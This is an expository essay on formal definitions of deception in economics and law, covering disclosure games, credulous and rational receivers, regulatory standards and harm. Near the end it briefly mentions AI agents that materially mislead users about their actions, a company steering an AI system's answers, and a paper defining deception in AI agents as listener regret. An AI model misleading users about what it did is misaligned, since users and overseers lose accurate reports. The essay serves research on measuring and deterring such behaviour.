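The choice of baseline matters most when a sender reveals part of what she knows. Sobel points out that partial disclosure can make the receiver's beliefs more accurate than the prior, and so pass a test that uses the prior as its baseline. It can still be deceptive in his sense, because the sender could have disclosed everything.

He illustrates this with disclosure games, in which the sender can hold back information but can't make false claims. Suppose half the cars in a market are sound, and half of the sound cars and half of the unsound ones have been inspected. A seller with an inspection report can show it or keep it to herself. She can't forge one, and buyers ignore anything else she says. Buyers pay $9,000 for a car they know is sound, and proportionately less when they are unsure.

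Sellers with good reports show them. Sellers with bad reports show nothing, and neither do sellers who have no report. Of 100 cars, then, 75 are offered without a report, 25 of them sound and 50 faulty. A buyer who sees no report gives the car a 1/3 probability of being sound and pays $3,000. A seller with a bad report hides it because she would get nothing if she showed it. This is the only equilibrium. If buyers knew that every seller had a report, they would assume that any hidden report was bad, and sellers would gain nothing by hiding one.

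The baselines give these verdicts on the silent sellers.

| Silent seller | Buyer's probability for the true state of the car | Compared with the prior | Compared with other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty car, has a bad report | rises from 1/2 to 2/3 | not misleading | deceptive, since the report would have made him certain |
| Faulty car, has no report | rises from 1/2 to 2/3 | not misleading | not deceptive |
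| Sound car, has no report | falls from 1/2 to 1/3 | misleading | not deceptive |

Sobel's verdicts are better here, because only the seller with the bad report is hiding anything. A test based on the prior clears her and blames the seller of the sound car, who has no report to show. Silence is on the whole a sign of a faulty car, so it brings buyers closer to the truth about her car and takes them further from the truth about his.

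### Which messages count as available

If a definition of deception depends on what else the sender could have said, someone has to decide which alternative messages count. Adding an alternative, while the receiver's reactions to the other messages stay the same, can change a message from non-deceptive to deceptive but never the reverse.

Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, goes through several advertising cases and names the alternatives in each. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as harmless to the environment but had fitted them with illegal devices to cheat emissions tests. It could have told the truth or said nothing. Kellogg's claimed that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 per cent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, but half the children in the study behind the claim showed no improvement. Kellogg's could have described the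 evidence completely or run an advertisement about something else. The choice of alternative matters because an advertisement about the cereal's taste would have left parents with whatever they already thought about attentiveness, and the claim may have improved on that. A full description of the study would have improved on it more, and a message is deceptive if even one alternative would have left the receiver closer to the truth.

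The test is harder to apply when a possible signal is never used. When land and amphibious females in the mating game share a vague signal, the only other signal in use is "aquatic", which would make the male rule out the truth, so the vague signal isn't deceptive. But suppose an amphibious female could also say "amphibious", although none ever does. Fallis and Lewis hold that a new signal has no meaning outside a strategy for sending it and wouldn't change the male's probabilities. If they are right, he would give the truth a probability of 1/3 after the new signal, compared with 1/2 after the vague one, so the vague signal still isn't deceptive. If he would instead believe the new signal, he would be certain of the truth, and the vague signal would be deceptive.

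The females behave the same way in either case, since a male who believed "amphibious" would take a female to the water, and her payoff would drop from 10 to 2. Whether they deceive him depends entirely on how he would react to a message they never send. The same can happen in Sobel and Crawford's model, where the sender reports only which segment contains the state. Sobel shows that one can always choose the receiver's reactions to unused messages so that nobody deceives him. With other reactions, some senders in the lowest states deceive him, even though everyone behaves the same way.

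Cost is another difficulty. Sobel counts revealing the truth as an option even if it is expensive, as long as it is feasible and credible. He gives the example of job applicants who could prove their ability, perhaps by taking a demanding degree. If the most able applicant decides that a degree isn't worth the money and applies without one, employers underestimate her, and on his definition she has deceived them. Few people would call that deception. One could exclude alternatives that cost too much, but then the definition needs a cost threshold after all.

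Finally, the definition works only if the sender knows the truth. If a forecaster honestly announces a 90 per cent chance of rain and it rains, then, taken literally, the definition implies that she deceived her listeners, because they would have been closer to the truth if she had called rain certain. Sobel's basic model avoids this by assuming that the sender knows the state. When he discusses whether a probability can be a lie, he suggests treating the probabilities themselves as states, with a word for each. That would also work here, because the state would be that the evidence supports 90 per cent, and her listeners' belief about it would be accurate.

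### Withholding

Once full disclosure counts as available, anything less is deceptive. A friend who has seen the lottery draw and truthfully tells you that the winning ticket is one of twenty has deceived you, because she could have named it. An airline passenger who doesn't mention her salary to the stranger in the next seat has also deceived him, if the state is what she earns and he would have believed her. Sobel says that his definition takes no position in advance on silence, but under it, silence that leaves the receiver with his prior is deceptive whenever the sender could have brought him closer to the truth.

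He accepts some of these consequences willingly. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient counts as a deceiver on his definition, and he mentions such cases as deception that may benefit the receiver. Fallis and Lewis, like Carson and Mahon, reject a definition this broad.

The passenger is the easier case for Sobel. In a model of a decision, the states are the facts that bear on the decision, and the passenger's salary doesn't bear on anything the stranger is about to do. The friend with the lottery ticket is harder, because you would very much like to know which ticket won. She seems to be excused because she owed you nothing and you knew she was holding something back. Sobel's definition includes neither fact, since it depends only on the beliefs the friend could have produced.

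### Too much deception

Sobel himself worries that the definition may permit "too much" deception. For any belief short of certainty, a region of other beliefs counts as closer to the truth, and the sender's message is deceptive if a different message would have produced any of them.

In the 2023 talk, Sobel renames his original test proportional deception and places it among several others, each matched to a kind of decision the receiver might face. Four of these tests form a series from strict to loose. The table applies them to a car with bad brakes. It compares a message m with an alternative n that would leave the buyer assigning a probability of 1/3 each to the car being sound, having bad brakes and having a bad engine. Each example counts as deceptive under the rule in its own row but not under the stricter rules above it. The last column treats all possible beliefs as points in a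 triangle and gives the share of its area in which m would be deceptive.

| Kind of deception | m is deceptive if, compared with n, | Example of a belief after m | Share of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | all false states gain in the same proportion | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0 (a line) |
| Constrained | the truth becomes less probable and no false state does, or m rules out the truth | (0.5, 0.15, 0.35) | 1/9 |
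| Proportional | the truth has no better odds against any false state, and worse odds against at least one | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 1/3 |
| Kullback–Leibler | the truth becomes less probable | (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) | 5/9 |

Sobel says that which of the four definitions is proper depends on what is known about the receiver's preferences. With only two states the choice makes no difference, because all four definitions then reduce to whether another message would have led the receiver to assign the truth a higher probability.

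Stricter rules also still count withholding information as deception. When the alternative is to make the receiver certain of the truth, even the rule for strong deception counts every message that leaves him in any doubt as deceptive. The friend with the lottery ticket deceives you under all four rules. Avoiding that result would require changing which messages count as available or adding a condition about something other than beliefs.

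## Naive, reasonable and rational receivers

Whether a message leaves someone further from the truth depends on how they interpret it. Suppose again that referees always add ten points to a candidate's mark, and one writes "80" for a candidate who deserves 70. A local employer who knows the custom subtracts ten and gets the right mark, but an employer from abroad takes the 80 literally and overestimates the candidate.

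Sobel notes that exaggeration is sometimes called puffery when the audience fully expects and discounts it. The referee's 80 is puffery to the local employer, but it deceives the employer from abroad.

The foreign employer is a credulous receiver, and Sobel showed that for credulous receivers, honesty and accuracy go together. This is not true for rational receivers. The seller of the sound car tells the whole truth but leaves her buyer in doubt, and the local employer ends up certain of the truth even though the referee lies. What a rational receiver learns from a statement depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. So Sobel's corresponding result for rational receivers is about the sender's whole strategy. If she tells the whole truth in every state, and the receiver knows this, his beliefs will be accurate.

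A mixed audience creates a problem for a sender who wants to deceive nobody. If the referee writes a plain "70", the foreign employer gets the right mark, but the local one subtracts ten and concludes the candidate deserves 60. By the comparative test, she has deceived the local employer, because "80" would have led him to the truth. Sobel proved that a sender can always avoid deception, but his proof assumes a single receiver. A referee who sends the same letter to both employers will deceive at least one of them whatever mark she writes, unless she can add a note explaining the mark.

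### An analyst with two audiences

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, work out what a self-interested sender does when only some of her audience is credulous. In one example, a financial analyst makes a forecast for a whole market. Let x be a share's true value. Investors want to act on x exactly, but the analyst wants their average response to be higher, at x + b, perhaps because her bank does business with the company. A fraction α of the investors are credulous and act on whatever number she announces. The others know her strategy and use it to infer x from the announcement.

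In equilibrium she announces x + b/α. The average response is then

α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x = x + b,

which is exactly what she wants.

Suppose the share is worth $100, she wants the market to act as if it were worth $105, and a quarter of investors are credulous. She announces $120. The credulous investors act on $120, the rest subtract $20 and act on $100, and the average is $105. She has no reason to announce more, because at $121 the rational investors would infer that the share was worth $101, and the average would rise to $106, more than she wants.

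Only the credulous investors are wrong about the share, and Sobel agrees that she deceives only them. The equilibrium is separating, so a rational investor always learns the truth.

In Kartik and colleagues' example, the analyst exaggerates more when fewer investors are credulous. If only a tenth of the market is credulous, she announces $150, and each credulous investor is wrong by $50 instead of $20. An investor's loss is the square of his error, so the average loss across the market rises from 100 to 250, even though she fools fewer people. In this model, teaching some credulous investors to discount forecasts makes things much worse for those who remain credulous.

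Rational investors, however, benefit when others are credulous. If everyone were rational, the analyst could convey x only roughly, like the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model. Credulous investors would overreact if she exaggerated too much, and this restrains her enough for rational investors to learn x exactly. The result holds only if there is no upper limit to what a share could be worth. If there is a limit, the analyst runs out of higher numbers to announce, so she can reveal x exactly only up to some point below the limit.

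Kartik and colleagues also consider a sender with a single receiver who may or may not be credulous. She exaggerates in this case too, even if he isn't credulous, as long as she thinks he might be. A profession could therefore keep inflating its claims for credulous readers who no longer exist, while everyone discounts the claims correctly and nobody is deceived.

The model also applies to the rules that separate a bank's research department from its investment bankers. If all investors were rational, a bank's bias would only make its research less informative, so the bank would want to separate the departments even without a law. If some investors are credulous, the bank can gain by deceiving them and may not separate the departments unless the law requires it. Such a law protects credulous investors and makes no difference to the others, who can decode the forecasts anyway.

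### What makes a belief false

Kartik and colleagues define deception as using communication to induce false beliefs and exploiting those beliefs to one's own advantage. They count a belief as false when it conflicts with the equilibrium strategies. They explicitly exclude bluffing in poker, because the bluffer's opponent has a belief that is "imprecise—but not incorrect".

This definition and Sobel's give the same result for the analyst but differ on rational receivers who remain unsure, such as the buyer who hears "sound" about a faulty car. All 25 liars have deceived a rational buyer on Sobel's definition, but none has on Kartik and colleagues', because the buyer's probability of 2/3 that the car is sound matches how often the word is true.

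The first view has some merit. The buyer has made no avoidable mistake, and the $6,000 price already allows for the risk of a lie. If he bought many cars in this market, he would get what he paid for on average, so his loss on this one is much like losing a fair bet.

But he bought one particular car, and its seller chose the word that hid its fault from him. Kartik and colleagues' definition compares his belief with how sellers behave in general, whereas Sobel's compares it with the condition of this car. Sobel's is closer to how people use the word "deception", since most would apply it to a poker bluff and to a lie that cost someone $6,000.

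Judging beliefs by the sender's strategy also has an odd result for buyers who are too suspicious. Suppose a buyer thinks that all fifty sellers of faulty cars say "sound", when only 25 do. After hearing "sound", he thinks the probability that the car is sound is 1/2, when it is actually 2/3. His belief is false in Kartik and colleagues' sense even if the car is sound and its seller has told him the whole truth. The only reason she doesn't count as a deceiver is that their definition also requires her to exploit the false belief.

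### Players who follow a rule

People who aren't credulous can also respond to messages in a fixed way. Sobel discusses the economist Vincent Crawford's 2003 model of lies about intentions. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, one player announces "I am going to play up" or "I am going to play down", and then both choose their moves at the same time. If both are rational, the receiver ignores the announcement, so the sender can't deceive him even if she is lying.

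Crawford adds players who follow simple rules. Some senders always do what they announce, and others always do the opposite. Some receivers believe every announcement, and others always expect the opposite. The remaining players are sophisticated, meaning that they know how common each type is and respond as well as they can.

For example, suppose the receiver wins if his move matches the sender's, and that of 100 receivers, 60 believe announcements and 40 expect the opposite. A sophisticated sender does best to announce "up" and play down. She beats the 60 believers, who play up, and loses to the 40 suspicious receivers, who play down. If the numbers were reversed, she would do better to announce "up" and play up. Her true statement would then mislead the suspicious majority, much as Pavel's true statement about Pinsk misled Trofim.

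According to *Towards a theory of deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), sophisticated players in Crawford's model do better than they could against rational opponents if enough people follow rules. If too few do, everyone earns what they would in a game between rational players.

Ettinger and Jehiel object that the people fooled in this model draw no inferences. They follow rules built into the model, while everyone who does draw inferences draws them correctly. Real victims of deception often have reasons for what they believe, sometimes quite good ones.

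### Accurate averages and a wrong conclusion

In Ettinger and Jehiel's own model, the victim reasons from figures that are accurate but too coarse. The two illustrate this with the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative, and the other half like eye contact and always make it. Manipulative people find it a slight effort and make it only when they have something to gain, which is in a fifth of their encounters.

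A man who knows only these overall rates meets someone who looks him in the eye. He calculates the probability that this person isn't manipulative as 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent. But if the person has something to gain from him, the correct probability is 50 per cent, because everyone makes eye contact in such encounters. Psychologists call his mistake the fundamental attribution error, which means underestimating how much people's behaviour depends on their situation.

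The model's best-known calculation comes from a game that two players play twice. Each time, one player chooses up or down while the other chooses left or right, and the second player pays the first the amount in the table. This is Sobel's simplified version. The 2005 paper allows the first player a third move, which she never uses in the equilibrium.

| Her move | He plays left | He plays right |
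|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

She is equally likely to be simple or shrewd. If she is simple, she knows only that he plays left half the time over the two rounds. Against that average, up earns her 4 and down earns her 3.5, so she always plays up. If she is shrewd, she knows what he will do in each round, so she plays up in the first and down in the second.

He knows how often each type plays up, but only as an average over both rounds. For the simple type the figure is 100 per cent, and for the shrewd type it is 50 per cent. When she plays up in the first round, he therefore calculates

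probability that she is simple = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

In fact both types always play up in the first round, so her move tells him nothing. With the correct figures, he would have calculated

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

Because he thinks she is probably simple, he expects her to play up again with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. He therefore plays right, where he expects to lose 3.7 on average, instead of left, where he expects to lose 4.2. If she is shrewd, she plays down and gets 7. Over the two rounds he loses 10 on average, when he could have limited his expected loss to about 7.8 by randomizing between left and right in the correct proportions.

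The rational car buyer arrived at 2/3 by the same calculation. His answer was correct because half the sellers of faulty cars do say "sound" in his situation. In the game, the one half combines a round in which the shrewd type always plays up with one in which she never does.

The shrewd player's victim uses Bayes's rule, and his beliefs are right on average, so he isn't credulous. But his belief is false in Kartik and colleagues' sense, because it conflicts with her actual strategy. Sobel counts her first move as deceptive too, since playing down would have revealed that she was shrewd. The move also counts as deceptive when his belief is compared with the prior, because the probability he assigns to the truth has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

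Situations like his are probably common. A buyer might learn from reviews that a dealer describes 95 per cent of his cars honestly, without learning that nearly all the lies are about the most expensive ones. Ettinger and Jehiel apply the same approach to bargaining in *A Theory of Deception* (2010), the published version of the paper. In the earlier version, they suggest that someone might be generous at first to mislead the other side about how willing they are to concede more.

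Receivers can also be too suspicious. Sobel describes a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász in which a receiver can pay to check what the sender tells him. The sender doesn't know how much checking would cost him, but he tends to assume she does. If checking is fairly cheap, he thinks she wouldn't dare lie, so he checks too little and trusts her too much. If it is very expensive, he thinks she is bound to lie, so he doesn't check and believes her less than he should.

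### How sceptical people are in experiments

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a similar tactic in the laboratory. Some senders were benevolent and others malevolent, and one period of communication, the key period, mattered more than the others. A malevolent sender could tell the truth until the key period and then lie. The false friend in Sobel's model, who gives good advice on small matters, behaves in much the same way.

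Malevolent senders used this tactic about 25 per cent of the time, and it earned more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers were not cautious in the key period if the sender hadn't lied before it. The standard equilibrium with fully rational players doesn't fit these results, but a model in which three-quarters of the participants reason coarsely, from averages, fits them better. That fraction is an estimate from the model, since the experimenters couldn't observe how people reasoned.

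Silence is a useful test of scepticism because theory makes a clear prediction about it. Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, which she can show or hide but not falsify, and she gains if the receiver guesses high. If she has a 5, she shows it. Silence then means that the number is at most 4, so a sender with a 4 shows hers too, and the same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2. A rational receiver should therefore conclude that a hidden number is a 1.

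The economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published an experiment on this kind of game in 2021. Senders disclosed good numbers and hid bad ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers and kept guessing too high unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, since their expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average.

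These results agree with the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues, in which most receivers took messages at face value. The importance of feedback suggests that scepticism depends on experience as much as on intelligence. A professional car dealer quickly learns what a missing inspection report usually means, but someone who buys a car every ten years may never learn this.

### The reasonable consumer

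When people interpret a message differently, a definition of deception has to specify whose interpretation counts. Sobel uses the sender's expectations about the receiver. By his definition, a referee who assumes every reader knows the custom doesn't deceive anyone, even if an employer from abroad takes her 80 literally. This makes sense in a theory of how senders choose their messages, but it would be a poor rule for advertising, because a company could avoid responsibility by not finding out how people understood its advertisements.

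The law judges advertisements by how an imagined consumer would understand them. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, American law was once meant to protect even "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". It required proof only that an advertisement had the capacity to deceive, not that anyone had been misled. Under that standard, an advertiser had to consider how the most literal-minded reader might take a claim.

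The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, adopted a different standard in 1983. It finds deception if three conditions hold:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

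According to a Department of Justice brief, the Commission applied the statement the next year in Cliffdale Associates. It restated the same conditions in a later policy document (FTC 2016). An advertisement only has to be likely to mislead, so the Commission can act before anyone has believed it. "Deceptive" in this sense therefore differs from the ordinary verb "deceive", which implies that someone was actually misled. Materiality concerns harm to the consumer, which Sobel treats separately from deception.

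Sobel points out that a "reasonable" consumer could be credulous, fully rational, or a mixture of the two. If reasonable consumers were fully rational and we used Kartik and colleagues' definition of deception, nobody could deceive them in equilibrium, and the Commission would have very little to do. If they were credulous, every exaggeration would be deceptive, including claims that almost everyone laughs at.

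In practice, the Commission's standard falls between the naive receiver and the rational one. American regulators generally leave puffery alone if ordinary consumers wouldn't take it seriously, but they don't expect people to work out an advertiser's equilibrium strategy. The experiments suggest this is sensible, because it would be strange to call people unreasonable for missing what a seller's silence implies if most people miss it.

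The Commission also adjusts the standard to the audience. If a practice mainly targets or affects a particular group, the FTC asks what a reasonable member of that group would think. The analyst's inflated forecast might therefore be harmless in a newsletter for professional traders and deceptive in a leaflet for people buying their first shares. This rule doesn't help much when she makes one announcement to everybody, the case Kartik and colleagues studied.

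European Union law uses the standard of an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also explicitly protects groups that are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour of only such a group, courts judge it from the viewpoint of the group's average member. Like the American rule, the same provision allows puffery, which is ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice added that the average consumer may be subject to cognitive biases, which makes this consumer more like the people in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiments.

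### What people expect from AI systems

The Commission still uses its three conditions. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the Commission proposed a policy statement applying them to AI systems. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving its users if it deliberately steers a system's answers away from what those users reasonably expect. Mistakes that result only from the limits of the technology don't count as deception.

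The proposal relies on the view that users may reasonably assume AI answers are as accurate as the technology allows, unless a company tells them otherwise. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the Commission argues that AI companies have led people to expect this. It cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking more than 90 per cent of the time.

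That figure shows that people trust the answers, but not why. Some users may be credulous. Others may have good grounds for their trust because they have found that the answers are usually right. Even these users could be misled in the way Ettinger and Jehiel describe if they knew how reliable a system was on average but didn't know that its maker had steered its answers on one subject.

The proposal also has a political purpose. The president had ordered the Commission to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposal doesn't make a serious case for overriding state laws, but does set out a fairly aggressive theory of what counts as deception by AI companies.

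### Whether the advertisement could be better

Any standard based on a typical consumer has to account for people who are not typical, since some readers will misunderstand almost anything. Researchers have put the average rate of misunderstanding, across all kinds of messages, at about 30 per cent. In a well-known case against the tyre company Firestone, a smaller share of people took a false message from the advertisement. That comparison doesn't show that the misunderstanding was unavoidable, because a clearer version of the same advertisement might have misled fewer people.

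In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Craswell proposed treating an advertisement as deceptive if it leaves some consumers with a false belief and the advertiser could reduce the resulting harm by changing the advertisement at acceptable cost. His test doesn't require that a fixed percentage of consumers be misled.

Suppose that a cough syrup advertisement leads ten readers in 100 to think that the syrup cures colds. If adding "relieves symptoms only" would correct eight of them and confuse nobody else, the original advertisement is deceptive. If the extra words would lead 15 other readers to think that the syrup doesn't work on coughs, the original may not be deceptive, even though the first ten readers are just as wrong. Whether it is deceptive depends partly on the new misunderstandings that changing it would cause.

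Craswell's proposal resembles Sobel's comparative test, since both compare the message with what else the sender could have said. But Craswell considers the whole audience at once, which helps in the case of the referee writing to two employers. Changing "80" to "70" would mislead the local employer instead of the foreign one. But she could easily add a note that referees in her country inflate marks by ten points, which would lead both employers to the right mark if they believed it. So her letter is deceptive without the note.

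Sobel concludes that an able job applicant deceives employers if she applies without an expensive degree that would prove her ability. Taking account of cost also improves on this verdict. On a test like Craswell's, she doesn't deceive them if the degree would cost more than their mistake.

The disadvantage is that two advertisements could give readers the same false belief, yet only one would count as deceptive, because the other would be too expensive to correct. That is acceptable for deciding which advertisements a regulator should try to change. It is harder to accept as an account of whether the readers were deceived, since they don't know what a correction would have cost.

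## Harm to the receiver

Craswell's test weighs the cost of changing an advertisement against the harm caused by its readers' mistakes. Some mistakes cause no harm. For example, a reader who wrongly thinks that a cough syrup cures colds, but never buys cough syrup, loses nothing. One could therefore say that an incorrect belief matters only when it leads to a worse decision.

Sobel calls this kind of harm damage and defines it separately from deception. Let U(θ, y) be the receiver's payoff from decision y when the state is θ, and let y(m) be his decision after message m. Then m is damaging in state θ if the sender has another message n such that

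U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)).

Both payoffs are for the true state, which the receiver may not know, so he can make the best decision his information allows and still be harmed. The definition covers only harm that comes from the choice of message. If someone divides a sum of money with a stranger and keeps most of it, the stranger is worse off because of the division, not because of a message, so the definition does not cover that harm.

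### A lie that changes nothing

In the market with fifty sound and fifty faulty cars, let the price now be fixed, so that the buyer only decides whether to buy. He gains 1 from a sound car, loses L on a faulty one and gets 0 if he walks away. A seller who sells a faulty car as sound pays a fine equal to her profit, so she still has no reason to prefer either word. After hearing "sound", a rational buyer gives probability 2/3 to the car being sound, and buying it brings him on average

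2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × L,

which is more than 0 if L is below 2.

Now suppose a seller calls her faulty car sound. If L, the loss from buying a faulty car, is 1, the buyer takes the car and loses 1. He would have walked away with 0 if she had called it faulty, so her message is damaging. If L is 3, he walks away whichever word she uses, so her message does no damage. But she deceives him to the same degree in both cases, because he thinks the probability that the car is faulty is 1/3 when he could have been certain of it.

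If deception required harm, only the first seller would have deceived anyone. That is hard to accept, because both sellers said the same false thing and produced the same belief. They differ only in how much a faulty car would cost the buyer, which a seller may not know.

American securities law treats the two questions separately, as Bertomeu and Cheynel point out. The regulator can act against a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, but investors usually have to show that the misstatement caused a loss to win damages in court. The questions are harder to separate in Bertomeu and Cheynel's own model, because the receiver chooses a number equal to what he expects, so any change in his expectation changes his decision. The car buyer has only two options, so his beliefs can change without changing his decision.

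*AgentDecept*, a test of AI agents, takes a middle position by counting a statement as deceptive if it "materially misleads" the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. The misleading part has to concern something important, but nobody has to show that the user lost anything.

A definition based on harm also gives odd results as lying becomes more common. With L at 3, the buyer needs to be at least 75 per cent confident that a car is sound before he buys. If 16 of the fifty sellers of faulty cars say "sound", he is 50/66, or 76 per cent, confident, and each of the 16 lies costs its buyer 3. If a seventeenth seller joins them, his confidence drops to 50/67, just under 75 per cent, and he stops buying. No single lie now harms him, but together the 17 lies make him miss all fifty sound cars, and he loses the average gain of 0.5 per car offered that he would have made if every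 seller had told the truth.

### When it pays to be open to deception

At L = 1, the buyer does better by listening to sellers who sometimes deceive him than by ignoring them. Sellers call 75 of every 100 cars "sound". He buys all 75, gaining 1 on each of the 50 that are sound and losing 1 on each of the 25 that are faulty, for an average gain of 0.25 per car offered. Without messages, he would expect 0 whether he bought or not, because half the cars are faulty.

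Sobel observes the same thing in the model he developed with Crawford, where the adviser always wants a higher decision than the receiver does. For example, the state might be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, with the adviser wanting the decision to be 0.1 above it. In equilibrium, she can convey at most whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 if it is below and 0.65 if it is above.

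If the state is 0.35, she truthfully says "above 0.3", and he overshoots by 0.3. If she had said "below 0.3", he would have undershot by 0.2. So her true message is damaging, and a lie would have led him to a smaller error. Even so, he is much better off overall with her advice than without it. His average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he always chose 0.5.

The message harms the receiver without deceiving him, at least by the comparative test. The only other message in use would have made him rule out the true state, so it could not have left him closer to the truth in Sobel's sense. The comparative test treats all false states alike, but this receiver prefers a slightly wrong belief to one that is correct but vague.

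Regulators may still have reason to restrict deception. The car buyer would get 0.5 per car from honest sellers, twice what he gets now. In his 2023 talk, Sobel notes that large penalties for deception can help receivers by forcing senders to reveal everything, and may help senders too. But if disclosure is expensive, restrictions can drive firms out of business and leave both sides worse off.

### Which decisions each kind of deception can harm

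Sobel gives several definitions of "further from the truth", all in terms of beliefs alone. He judges when each is appropriate by asking whose decisions the less accurate belief would make worse.

For each definition of deception, he looks for a family of preferences that matches it, meaning that one belief is more deceptive than another if and only if no receiver with preferences in the family does better with the first belief in the true state and at least one does worse. He assumes that receivers always choose what is best given their beliefs. His 2020 paper contains results of this kind for strong deception and for his original definition, and the 2023 talk adds more. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, the abstract of a later talk, describes the same programme.

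| Kind of deception | Receivers it can harm but never help | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | all | any |
| Proportional (the original definition) | those with one right decision for each state | which repair to order |
| Yes-or-no | those who accept or refuse an offer | whether to buy |
| Kullback–Leibler | those with logarithmic payoffs | how to spread a stake over every possibility |

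A message m is strongly deceptive if some alternative n would have given the receiver the same belief with extra weight on the truth. Whatever the receiver wants, that extra weight can't lead him to a decision that does worse in the true state, because it counts against such a decision. But he may make the same decision after both messages, as the buyer with L = 3 does, and Sobel has to exclude that case to prove that strong deception is damaging. Sobel regards the exclusion as a technicality, and for the theorem it is. It matters more to anyone who thinks deception requires harm, because in the excluded case m is strongly deceptive but leaves the receiver no worse off than n would have.

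The original definition counts more messages as deceptive and therefore protects fewer kinds of receiver. In the earlier example, the car has bad brakes. Suppose that after n a buyer would give a probability of 1/4 to the car being sound, 1/2 to bad brakes and 1/4 to a bad engine, but after m he would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The original definition makes m deceptive. If the buyer can order one repair or none, and gains the same amount from any correct choice, he correctly has the brakes repaired after n but wrongly leaves the car alone after m. If the gains differ between correct choices, he multiplies each probability by its gain and chooses the option with the largest result. Whether he chooses correctly then depends only on how probable the truth is relative to each alternative, given the gains. Since m doesn't raise the probability of the truth relative to any alternative, it can never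 turn a wrong choice into a right one.

But the same deception, m, can help a buyer who faces a different decision. Suppose a warranty costs 1 and pays 5 if the engine is bad. After n, the buyer thinks there is a 1/4 chance of a bad engine and buys the warranty, which is wasted if the car's problem is bad brakes. After m, he puts the chance at 1/6, so he declines the warranty and saves 1.

For a yes-or-no purchase, the test depends on the total probability the receiver assigns to the states in which he would want to accept. A message is deceptive if, compared with an alternative, it raises that total when he ought to refuse, or lowers it when he ought to accept. The lie about the faulty car is therefore deceptive even when L is 3. It doesn't harm that buyer, but the definition requires only possible harm, and the lie would harm a buyer with L = 1 and benefit no buyer in the family.

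The yes-or-no version also works better in two cases that were awkward for the original. In the first, a male firefly must decide whether to fly down, and he wants to only for a mate. When a predator flashes, a male who has fully adjusted to predators puts the probability of a mate at 2/3, compared with 0 if she had stayed dark. Under this version she deceives him, even though her flash also makes him more suspicious of her than darkness would. In the second, an evil liar says he is good to a listener who only has to decide whether to trust him. Under this version he deceives the listener, no matter how finely one divides the states.

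In the logarithmic case, the receiver divides a fixed stake among all the possible states and earns a return only on the share he puts on the true one. Each doubling of that return is worth the same to him. He does best by staking in proportion to his probabilities, so his payoff depends only on the probability he gives to the true state. If his belief about the car with bad brakes is (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) instead of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), he puts 20 per cent of his stake on the true state instead of 33 per cent.

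That same change could help a buyer who orders one repair. Suppose he gains 1 from a correct brake repair, 1.5 from a correct engine repair and 0.1 from correctly leaving the car alone. If he considers the three cases equally likely, he orders the engine repair. If his probabilities are (0.75, 0.2, 0.05), he orders the brake repair, which is the one he needs.

Sobel recommends that regulators choose among these definitions, which requires knowing what consumers are deciding. Regulators often do know this. In the Volkswagen case, the customer was deciding whether to buy a diesel car. In another of his cases, the company Machinima paid people to include footage of the Xbox games console in their YouTube videos and asked them not to mention the payments. The viewers were choosing between consoles, which is closer to a problem with one right answer for each state. The maker of POM Wonderful,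 a pomegranate juice, claimed that the juice could reduce the risk of heart disease, and its customers might also have been deciding how much to buy. For such decisions, Sobel offers another definition, under which a seller deceives if she exaggerates when a milder exaggeration was available.

Dependence on context is a drawback when one advertisement reaches people with different decisions to make. A seller who knows nothing about them has to use the test for strong deception, which few messages fail unless she could have made the truth certain. Still, the programme explains why accuracy has no single correct measure. Two errors of the same size in a receiver's probabilities can do him very different amounts of harm.

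### Regret

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) makes harm part of its definition of deception. The definition is meant for artificial agents, since a developer who wants to train a system not to deceive needs a quantity to penalise. In the paper's example, Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about features such as the number of bedrooms, and Luca then decides whether to sign up for a showing. The formal setting is a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts over several steps without seeing the whole state.

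The speaker's deceptiveness is the listener's regret:

regret = the listener's expected reward if he had acted on his prior beliefs − his expected reward after the exchange.

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. Put simply, she has deceived him if he would have done better not to talk to her. (The formula as printed subtracts in the opposite order, but the explanation beside it makes the meaning clear.)

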